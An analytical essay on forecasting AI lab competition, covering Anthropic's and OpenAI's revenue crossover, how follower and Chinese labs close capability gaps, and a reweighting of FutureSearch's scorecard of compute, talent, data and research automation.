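To calculate its revenue run rate, Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adds a month's subscription fees multiplied by 12, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. Willison (2026) quoted the same definition from Reuters Breakingviews in May, so a change of formula probably doesn't explain the growth since then. OpenAI combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection from recent usage, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It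 Desperately Needs Growth*. Neither figure is a standard accounting measure.

The faster a company grows, the more its annualized revenue exceeds its revenue for the calendar year. Anthropic ended 2025 with more than $9 billion in annualized revenue but recorded only $4.6 billion over the year. 董 reports that in October, OpenAI expected about $35 billion in revenue for all of 2026, half the annualized revenue it hoped to reach by December.

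The crossover in full-year revenue can therefore come later than the crossover in annualized revenue, though here both fall in 2026. Anthropic recorded $33.2 billion in the first three quarters, so it needs less than $2 billion in the fourth to beat the total OpenAI expected for the year.

### What the interval covered

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the crossover date began in February 2026, so it contained the April crossover and the forecast passed the usual check. But the model behind it was badly wrong about Anthropic's revenue, and what the interval measured explains why.

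Epoch AI said its intervals came from the statistical noise in the data and were "not all-things-considered forecasts". The calculation assumes that each company has one fixed growth rate. The intervals reflect uncertainty about that rate and the scatter of reported figures around the trend line. They don't account for the possibility that the rate will change, as Anthropic's did in early 2026.

Putting the ends of the two growth intervals into the formula, with the same rounded starting values, gives crossover dates between July and November 2026. The published interval is wider, presumably because it also includes the scatter of individual reports. A forecaster who thinks Anthropic's growth could be anywhere from 4-fold to 25-fold, while OpenAI's stays at 3.4-fold, would get a much wider range, from May 2026 to 2030. The range extends further on the late side because the crossover date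 gets later without limit as the two growth rates approach each other.

### Why fast growth didn't slow in time

It was reasonable to expect a slowdown. You and Bye (2026) point out in *An update on AI's most important number* that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year. Companies run out of easy customers, and competitors cut prices. Anthropic was already growing far faster than is normal for such companies, and there were signs that it had begun to slow.

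You and Bye add the two labs' revenue together to test whether Anthropic was merely taking customers from OpenAI. Combined annualized revenue was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by that August. It grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 7.5-fold a year in the first part of 2026. Because combined revenue grew faster as it got larger, Anthropic's gains can't have come mainly at OpenAI's expense.

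The usual argument assumes that a company is selling roughly the same product to a market that is filling up. You and Bye suggest that the product changed when coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, became good enough for much wider use around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Each new use brings its own burst of adoption, and a company's growth can be a series of these bursts. They see ChatGPT as a precedent. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022 and reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in 2023 as ChatGPT spread, then slowed to threefold growth in 2024.

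This explanation is plausible, but it is easier to give in hindsight. A forecaster in January could have known that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within six months of launch, and still have struggled to predict $30 billion for the whole company by April. Futurum Group puts Claude Code at just over $2.5 billion in February, so either most of the growth came from other sources, perhaps including other companies' coding tools that run on Anthropic's models, or Claude Code's revenue rose very sharply in the following weeks.

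Growth in Anthropic's recorded revenue slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also returned to an operating loss. People who expected a slowdown were right, but it came after Anthropic had overtaken the larger lab.

### The position in December 2026

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion on 31 October, up from about $71 billion a month earlier, according to Ehsan. The filing that disclosed the figure also warns that growth will slow, possibly sharply. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI ended November at roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months before and about 20% below its internal expectations. In October it hoped to approach $70 billion by the end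 of the year, which would now require 40% growth in December.

The deduction needed to erase Anthropic's lead is about 38%, as it was in July. Both companies' revenues are now lower relative to Epoch AI's trends than they were in the summer. OpenAI is about 18% below its trend. Anthropic is 20% above its trend, down from 70%, and grew at an annualized rate of only 2.4-fold between July and October.

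The formula can also estimate when OpenAI, which is now behind, would retake the lead. If OpenAI returned to 3.4-fold growth and Anthropic kept growing 2.4-fold, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic in about 1.4 years, in the spring of 2028. If OpenAI's revenue stays flat while Anthropic's keeps growing, there is no crossover.

The method works much less well for labs that are further behind. You and Bye found no other dedicated model developer with revenue above $1 billion a year in the latest figures they had, from late 2025 or 2026. Suppose one reached $1 billion today and grew tenfold a year, while Anthropic grew 2.4-fold. It would catch up in just over three years, when both companies would have annualized revenue of about $1.2 trillion. Anthropic itself averaged elevenfold annual growth while going from $1 billion to $81 billion, but that period lasted only 22 months, and its growth had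 slowed considerably by the end.

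## Measuring whether followers close the capability gap

Unlike revenue, capability has no natural unit, and a lab's best model improves in jumps a few times a year. A forecaster has to decide how to measure the gap between the leader and a follower before predicting whether the follower will catch up. The gap in points is the leader's score minus the follower's on the same day. The gap in months is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current score. If the leader's best model scores 160 today, the follower's scores 150, and the leader first reached 150 nine months ago, the follower is ten points and nine months behind.

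### Points and months

A follower's gap to the leader can grow in points while shrinking in months. In June 2024 the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's capabilities index, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, was 3.5 points below the best model in the world, and GPT-4 had passed its level almost 15 months earlier. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 5.2 points below the best model but only 4.4 months behind.

This happened because the top score barely moved in the year after GPT-4, so even a small gap in points meant a long lag. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, a gap of 5.2 points is a lag of 4.4 months. The scores of older models are uncertain by several points, so the 15-month figure is approximate.

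Releases also affect the measures differently. When the leader releases a better model, the gap in points jumps, but the gap in months doesn't change that day, because the follower still matches the same old model. Until the next release, the gap in points stays the same while the gap in months grows by a day every day. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from mid-June. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, matched a model OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier but scored nine points below Claude Fable 5, which had come out the week before.

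The choice of index can matter even more than the choice of unit. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) puts Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier on Epoch AI's index but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis'. When the author extended the trends, Chinese models were projected to overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis' index but never on Epoch AI's. The author reasonably trusts Epoch AI's index more, because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the data instead of using weights that someone chose.

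### Do labs improve more where they are behind?

Raman and colleagues tested this with Arena's ratings of 422 models from 59 organizations, covering March 2024 to September 2026. They used eight skill categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing, and looked at what happened each time a developer's top-rated model changed. Twelve developers had at least four such changes with enough ratings to use, which gave 106 changes, or 848 observations across the eight categories.

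For each observation they recorded the gap, meaning the best rival's score minus the outgoing model's score just before the release. They then recorded how much better the new model was than the old one, and fitted this equation:

improvement = the lab's usual gain in this category + the typical gain in this category that quarter + β × gap + error

β is the catch-up coefficient, and they estimated it at 0.48. If a lab's gap is ten points larger, its next model tends to gain 4.8 points more. The standard error is 0.117, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.71. The coefficient was positive for ten of the twelve developers when Raman and colleagues estimated it separately for each.

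The first two terms on the right are fixed effects, which remove differences between labs and between quarters, leaving mostly a comparison of each lab with itself. A lab that trails by 40 points in coding at one release and by 30 at another should gain 4.8 points more after the first release than after the second. We can't infer from this whether a lab that always trails by 200 points will ever get closer.

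### Catching up or regression to the mean

Chance alone can produce a positive coefficient. Suppose a model's measured score is ten points too low because of an unlucky run of votes. Its gap then looks ten points too large, and so does the improvement when a new model replaces it.

Raman and colleagues checked in two ways how much of the measured catch-up came from noise in the ratings. They first subtracted the effect expected from Arena's reported margins of error, which lowered the coefficient only from 0.487 to 0.480. Then they split 116,257 individual votes at random into halves and rated every model once on each half. Any difference between a model's two ratings is noise, since the model hasn't changed. The false catch-up coefficient averaged 0.10 over 20 splits, well short of 0.48. The votes came from only four months of 2025 and three of the eight categories, so this check gives the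 rough size of the effect but can't be used to correct the estimate.

The coefficient stayed positive in every other check, but its size varied. It was 0.46 for releases in 2025 and 0.85 for those in 2026. It was 0.33 in one half of the releases and 0.50 in the other, and it rose to 0.95 when the regression also allowed for some releases being better overall than others.

A more important check for forecasters splits the gap into the lab's own weakness and the rival's strength. If the lab's outgoing model was ten points weaker in a category, its successor was only 3.6 points weaker. If the rival was ten points stronger, the successor was no better, and the estimated effect was slightly negative. So labs recovered from their own weak spots, but there was no sign that a stronger rival led them to improve more. A lab that releases a poor coding model and then a normal one would fit this pattern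 without gaining on any rival in the long run.

The 0.48 estimate may be too high for a typical challenger for two further reasons. The regression estimates each lab's usual gain from only about nine releases, which makes labs appear to return to their own average faster than they do. The sample also leaves out developers that released too few leading models to qualify, some of which presumably fell behind and gave up.

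Raman and colleagues warn that their data can't show either that competition on leaderboards causes followers to catch up or that differences in Arena scores matter much to users.

### Why catching up doesn't imply overtaking

Suppose a follower starts 100 points behind and closes 48% of its gap with each release, while the leader gains 20 points between the follower's releases. The first release cuts the gap to 52 points, and the leader's progress then widens it to 72. After the next two rounds, the gap is 57 and then 50 points, and it eventually settles near 42.

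The settling point is easy to calculate. The gap stops changing when the amount the follower closes equals the amount the leader adds:

0.48 × gap = 20, so gap = 20 / 0.48 ≈ 42

From then on, each of the follower's releases cuts the gap to 22 points, but the gap grows back to 42 before the next release, so the follower never gets ahead. If the leader gained 40 points between releases instead of 20, the gap would settle at 83.

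In this example, the follower can overtake only if one of its releases is much better than the rule predicts. If individual releases vary around the rule's predictions with a standard deviation of 20 points, a follower at the steady gap has about a one in seven chance of finishing ahead with its next model. The chance of overtaking therefore depends heavily on how much releases vary, which the catch-up coefficient doesn't measure.

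The example illustrates the logic and is not a prediction about real labs. The 0.48 comes from comparisons across skill categories with fixed effects, not from overall scores. The example also assumes that a follower responds to the leader's gains, but Raman and colleagues found no evidence that followers do this.

### The top of the Arena is more crowded

Followers have got closer to the leader on Arena. According to Raman and colleagues, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. The gap to the 20th fell by 61% and the gap to the 50th by 66%.

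Some of this narrowing could come from labs releasing many similar models, but the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4-fold, and the number within 200 points grew 1.4-fold. Users still prefer the answer from a developer 100 points behind the leader about 36% of the time. Customer use has also become less concentrated. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, the effective number of developers (the number of equally popular ones that would give the same concentration) rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

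Arena may exaggerate the convergence. If most users ask questions that all the leading models answer well, their votes won't distinguish the models, even if one is much better at hard problems. Epoch AI's index, which includes harder tests, shows no similar narrowing of the gap between the best models and the best open-weight ones.

### How far open-weight and Chinese models trail

Open-weight models are models whose parameters anyone can download. Many of the best come from Chinese labs, though Meta, Google and OpenAI have also released some. Some Chinese labs keep their best models closed.

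To estimate the lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day from January to late May 2026 and looked for the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than it. The average lag was four months, or eight points. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. If it must have the higher score in the actual data, the lag is six months. That is closer to the seven months the frontier would take to gain eight points at its recent pace.

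Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of the lag in narrower skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the lag in cybersecurity, the area where governments worry most about models that anyone can download.

| Followers | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, 2023 to October 2025 | General index (Epoch AI) | 3 |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General index (Epoch AI) | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
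| Chinese models since 2023 | General index (Epoch AI) | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | Cybersecurity (AISI) | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 |
| Open-weight models, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | About 7 |

AISI found a smaller gap for GLM-5.2 than the 6 to 10 months it had found for earlier open-weight models. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on short tasks and one from seven months earlier on longer exercises. Epoch AI's later figure comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

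Public benchmarks may understate how far behind the followers are, because labs can train for them. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones.

FutureSearch cites a CAISI estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind as further evidence that less public tests show a wider gap, but Epoch AI's mostly public tests show nearly the same lag for that model. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2 in April 2026, eight and a half months after the frontier had passed that level. This lag is longer than the four-month average largely because DeepSeek's model wasn't the best open-weight model at the time. A group's lag is that of its most capable member, so most individual challengers are further behind than the group's figure suggests.

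*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap moves in cycles. A leading lab finds a new method and jumps ahead, then the others work out how to copy it. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. They took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the era of AI agents, and six months to match GPT-5.2. The paper concludes from these times and an earlier cycle that catch-up time halves in each era.

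Three cycles are not much evidence for a law, especially when the paper selects both the starting points and the benchmarks. The catch-up times also measure only how long followers take to match the first model of each era, while the leaders keep releasing better ones. When Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 on these tests in April 2026, it was still about seven and a half points behind the best model on Epoch AI's index.

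### How methods spread

Followers can copy leaders by using published research, hiring their staff, or training on their models' outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that these methods probably couldn't make up for having only a tenth of a leader's computing power.

Even a little public information can help followers a lot, because once they know that something works, they know where to spend their effort. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. It scored about 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Several labs also had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

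Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but they move to richer labs as well as away from them. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living, so the richer labs may gain more from these moves than they lose.

Training on a stronger model's outputs, often called distillation, mainly helps the follower. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, perhaps 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Epoch AI guesses that distillation can save a follower several times its computing power, though probably not ten times. Distilled models also lose some of the original's ability. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a set of hard science questions, while smaller models distilled from it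 scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 49.1% with 7 billion.

Followers can also narrow the gap by building on open releases. According to people quoted in *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, DeepSeek releases a strong base model that other Chinese labs can download, and those labs close much of the remaining gap by training it further. If that is right, the progress of several Chinese labs depends on one of them, and forecasters shouldn't treat their chances of catching up as independent.

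All these channels help a follower catch up to what the leader has already done. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep working in the meantime. To get ahead, the follower needs an advance of its own, which is more likely to put it in the lead if it is already close. Leaders can also make distillation less effective by keeping their best models private.

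### What gap data can forecast

In March 2026, Arena had Anthropic at 1,503 points, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481, according to Stanford HAI (2026). At those scores, users would have preferred Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's only about 53% of the time. Several labs were still close to the top at the end of the year, as someone who had followed the shrinking gaps could have predicted.

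The same data would have been little help in naming the leader. By late November, Google had moved from third to first among the labs, and Meta, which wasn't among the six that Stanford listed in March, was second. When the leading labs are this close, their order on a given day depends on who released a model most recently and how good that model is, and an average rate of catching up doesn't include either.

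Gap data are more useful for predicting when followers will reach a fixed level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched in April 2026, would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index, and projects that a Chinese model will match it around 7 March 2027. This 11-month lag is about twice the backward-looking gap for Kimi K3, because Chinese models improve more slowly than American ones in the projection. The 90% band runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Like Epoch AI's interval for the revenue crossover, it assumes that the trend continues, so the real uncertainty is wider.

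## The factors experts weigh and how the weights change the answer

When several labs score within a few points of each other, their past scores do little to predict next year's leader. Some forecasters therefore list the inputs that go into a good model, judge each lab on each one, and combine the judgements into a ranking. FutureSearch did this in January 2026 to predict which lab would lead at the end of the year. It published every rank, so readers can redo the calculation with other assumptions.

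### Five labs, five factors

The author ranked each lab from 1 (best) to 5 on five factors and averaged the ranks. He based the ranks mostly on where the labs stood in January, with some allowance for the near future.

| | Model quality | Data | Compute | Talent | Research automation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
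| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

He ranked Anthropic first on model quality because he thought Claude Opus 4.5 was probably the best model overall. Google led in images and video, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was strong at mathematics, xAI's Grok models were underwhelming, and Meta's Llama 4 was "a bust".

Google ranks first for data because of Search, YouTube, Gmail and Docs, and Meta ranks second because of its social networks. For compute, Google has its own chips and doesn't depend on another company's cloud. xAI was expanding its Colossus site in Memphis towards a million chips, while OpenAI had signed many partnerships that might not materialise.

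The last two columns, talent and automation, are more subjective. He believed Anthropic had the strongest sense of mission and the fewest departures, and that OpenAI would have led on talent without its "massive talent exodus". He doubted that Google's researchers were driven enough. On automation, he thought Anthropic's coding agent had made the company's staff more productive, and he relied on anecdotes that Google's engineers hardly used such tools.

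Google has the best average, but the author picked Anthropic because he gives talent and research automation more weight.

### How much extra weight the pick needs

Suppose talent and automation each get a weight of w, and the other three factors keep a weight of 1. The lab with the lowest total wins:

Anthropic: 1 + 5 + 5 + w + w = 11 + 2w

Google: 2 + 1 + 1 + 3w + 3w = 4 + 6w

The totals are equal when 4w = 7, so Anthropic passes Google once w exceeds 1.75. At that point talent and automation make up 54% of the total weight, compared with 40% in the plain average. The author didn't publish his weights, so readers can't tell whether he had a weight of 2 or 10 in mind.

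He thought Anthropic's success with so little data showed that data matters less than people believe. If data gets no weight and the other four factors count equally, Anthropic averages 2.0 and Google 2.25. A forecaster can therefore pick Anthropic without special confidence in automated research, but only by giving data less than a quarter of the weight that each other factor gets.

No set of positive weights puts OpenAI first. OpenAI beats Google only on talent and automation, and Anthropic beats OpenAI on both. Extra weight on those two factors therefore helps Anthropic more than OpenAI, while extra weight on data or compute helps Google more. Google also beats Meta and xAI on every factor, so with these ranks only Google or Anthropic can come first. The author still thought OpenAI had a real chance and put it "perhaps" level with Google for second place.

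### What ranks hide

Ranks don't show how large the gaps between labs are. The author called Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "effectively tied" on model quality, but the table ranks them 1, 2 and 3. If all three got a 2, OpenAI's average would improve to 2.6 and Anthropic's would worsen to 2.8. Anthropic would then pass Google only if w were above 2.

Scores can show how big a gap is only if they have a meaningful unit. In *Anthropic*, a PitchBook report for investors, Rolfes (2026) rated the quality of Anthropic's business at 8.2 out of 10 and OpenAI's at 4.8. He then divided Anthropic's $965 billion valuation by its score to get $117.7 billion per "quality point". This treats every point as worth the same amount, which is hard to justify for a scale that an analyst designed.

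A scorecard can also count one advantage several times. Fortune (2025) suggested that Claude's popularity among developers might be helping Anthropic recruit, and a good coding model also speeds up a lab's own research. Anthropic may therefore have ranked first for model quality, talent and automation partly because it had an excellent coding model in January. Giving extra weight to talent and automation would count that one advantage even more heavily.

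Adding capital as a sixth factor would create a similar problem, because a lab that has raised a lot of money would get credit for the money and again for the chips it bought. According to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*, Anthropic and the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai spend more on compute than on everything else combined.

### Compute owned and compute used

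The compute column has held up least well. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much computing power each lab was using in December 2025, just before FutureSearch made its forecast. The unit is the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, and other chips count in proportion to their rated speed.

| | FutureSearch's rank | Millions of H100 equivalents used | 90% range |
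|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta | 3 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI | 2 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The orders differ partly because the parent companies don't give all their chips to their AI labs. Google owned about five million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs services such as recommendations. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute. FutureSearch was also looking ahead to what xAI might build.

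Google has a clear lead with the original compute column, but correcting that column to Epoch AI's order gives Google, Anthropic and OpenAI the same average, 2.2. Extra weight on compute then puts OpenAI first, extra weight on data puts Google first, and extra weight on any of the other three factors puts Anthropic first.

But the correction is uncertain too. The compute ranges for OpenAI and Google overlap, and if Google is first and OpenAI second, Google leads again with 2.0. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's figure comes from its own disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts of power, converted into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives nearly the same answer, 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure is based on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in making its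 rival look small, and Epoch AI widened the range to allow for errors.

### Buying more during the year

Anthropic is catching up with OpenAI in compute spending, although FutureSearch thought that labs using other people's chips could at best avoid falling further behind. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. At those growth rates, the two would be level in about three years, according to the crossover formula used for revenue.

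The gap in dollars has closed faster than that. Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion over the whole year. But Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term capacity that quarter, and it says such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its spending therefore probably grew faster than its computing power.

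Anthropic also signed long contracts for compute. In April it agreed to pay Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for up to five gigawatts of capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). By November its commitment to Google's cloud was about $121.3 billion. It also rented all of Colossus 1 from xAI, which FutureSearch had ranked second for compute, with Anthropic last. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic had been using in December.

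A lab's compute rank in January was therefore a poor predictor of its compute in November. A lab with enough revenue could buy capacity from its rivals, and a scorecard that treats each factor as separate and fixed can't show this.

### Capital

FutureSearch left capital out of its table, though it noted that xAI had just raised $20 billion and that this could change the forecast quickly. Anthropic's finances ended up changing more. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, found that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with larger cash reserves than Anthropic at the end of June. Nolan reported that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit by the end of September. That covers only about a sixth of its compute commitments, and the rest has to come from future revenue or new investment.

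Observers disagree about whether Anthropic spent too little on compute early on. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argued that Anthropic had underestimated demand and would likely suffer for it. Investors in the spring took the opposite view. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic had shown discipline.

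Anthropic's third-quarter results support part of Kim's argument, since a shortage of compute led it to pay a premium for late capacity, and it made an operating loss. But it had passed OpenAI in revenue months earlier and had not lost the lead by the end of November.

### Talent

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. Google DeepMind hired about 12 people per departure in the second quarter of 2023 and about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

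These ratios support FutureSearch's choice of the top two labs for talent, in that order, but they exaggerate the differences. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year and DeepMind's by 27%. If both lost 10% of their staff each year, Anthropic would hire about 16 people per departure and DeepMind fewer than 4, just because Anthropic is growing faster. The ratios also count every researcher equally, whereas a forecaster probably cares most about a few dozen senior people.

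Google also lost several senior researchers. In June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. In August, chief scientist Jeff Dean left with three senior colleagues to found a startup, and Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind.

Less than three months later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index, and at the end of November Google held the first three places on Arena. This suggests that summer departures are weak evidence about who will lead in December, because any effect takes longer than that to appear. Senior staff may still matter, since the people who left may have done much of the work on Gemini 4, and their absence may only show in later models.

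### Data

The effect of data is harder to test because labs rarely disclose what they train on. The outcomes fit FutureSearch's suspicion that a general advantage in data is worth little. Anthropic ranked last for data but led the Artificial Analysis index for much of the autumn, and Llama 4 had failed despite Meta's second-place ranking.

Data may still affect what a model is good at. Google's and Meta's models are relatively strong at creative writing and long conversations on Arena, and the two companies also have the most data from ordinary consumers. This could be a coincidence, or both companies may have designed their models for consumers. If data does help explain these strengths, it should count for more in a forecast of the Arena leader than in one of the index leader, but a scorecard for AI "broadly construed" doesn't separate the two.

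### Distribution

Access to customers affects a lab's revenue more than it affects the quality of its models. OpenAI serves around a billion people but earns less than Anthropic, so the number of users is a poor measure of that access. Anthropic relies on large accounts. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 of its customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 had spent more than $10 million.

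Most of Anthropic's growth seems to have come from customers it already had. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that the customers it had a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much. Quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year. If the two figures cover comparable periods, those customers account for roughly three quarters of current revenue. A forecaster who looked only at how many new customers each lab could reach would have missed this.

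According to The Decoder, the two leading startups take 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI startups, a group that excludes Google and Meta. American businesses are slowly starting to use alternatives. Fortune (2026) cites spending data from the payments company Ramp, in which 6.1% of businesses that buy AI paid in July for platforms that offer open-source and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January.

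### Rich challengers that didn't take the lead

Meta had more data than any lab except Google and about a million H100 equivalents, and it offered top researchers enormous pay packages. These resources brought it close to the front after Llama 4 failed. By September it had one of the top five models on the Artificial Analysis index, and by late November it was fourth on Arena, but it hadn't reached first place on either leaderboard.

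xAI's results don't clearly show whether compute can make up for weaknesses elsewhere. FutureSearch ranked the lab second for compute and last for talent and automation, and in late November it had no model in Arena's top ten. Its weaknesses in talent and automation may explain this, but it may also have had less compute than people thought, since Epoch AI estimates that it used about a third as much as OpenAI. xAI then rented part of its capacity to a competitor, which suggests that its researchers couldn't put those chips to more valuable use, or that it needed the money more.

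### Chinese labs

Chinese labs have far fewer resources. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, and they expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Neither comparison covers all the chips Chinese labs use, some of which come from Nvidia.

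The revenue gap is about as wide. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Fortune (2026) reported that in 2025 MiniMax had revenue of $79 million and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, had $104.8 million. Anthropic's revenue that year was 25 times the two combined.

Yet the best Chinese models trail the frontier by only months, and they are cheap. Fortune (2026) reported that the five most-used models on OpenRouter in mid-July were all Chinese. Because followers can copy leaders' methods, compute and revenue are better evidence that a Chinese lab won't lead soon than of how far behind it will be.

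### Research automation

FutureSearch expects research automation to decide the race, but outsiders can barely measure it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes new metrics because the existing data are mostly benchmark results, which may not reflect how much research AI systems do inside a lab.

The evidence from 2026 shows heavy use of AI at both of FutureSearch's top two labs. Epoch AI finds that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month. Anthropic warned investors in November that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. But spending on agents measures how much researchers use them, not how much faster the research goes, and Anthropic's warning is an expectation, not a measurement. Neither shows which of the two labs is ahead, or whether Google has caught up since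 January. The ranks in this column are the least certain in the table, and the author's pick gives them extra weight. Whether such gains compound is a separate question.

### What expert panels add

Asking many people can reduce the influence of one author's judgement. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, covered AI research and AI companies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the main results. None of them is a forecast of which lab will lead, but several are relevant to the factors experts weigh.

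In one question, panelists forecast when at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032 and the median superforecaster by the end of 2033, and both groups gave 5% by the end of 2027. Most panelists therefore don't expect a handful of people with AI systems to replace a large staff in the next year or so. This is a reason to keep talent in the scorecard, although the forecasts are about company valuations rather than frontier models.

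The median expert also expected the value per employee of top AI companies to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030. For 2026, the range was wide, with a 25% chance of $13 million or less and a 25% chance of $21 million or more.

Experts expected the world's hyperscale data centers (those with at least 100 megawatts) to reach 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and superforecasters expected 86, a difference that isn't statistically significant. At either level, the labs can't keep expanding at their recent pace. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and the company expects low double-digit gigawatts in 2027. If it had 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and kept tripling every year, it would need 108 by the end of 2029, more than either group expects for all hyperscale data centers a year later. If these forecasts are right, capacity will become scarcer,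 and compute may deserve more weight in a forecast for 2029 than in one for 2026.

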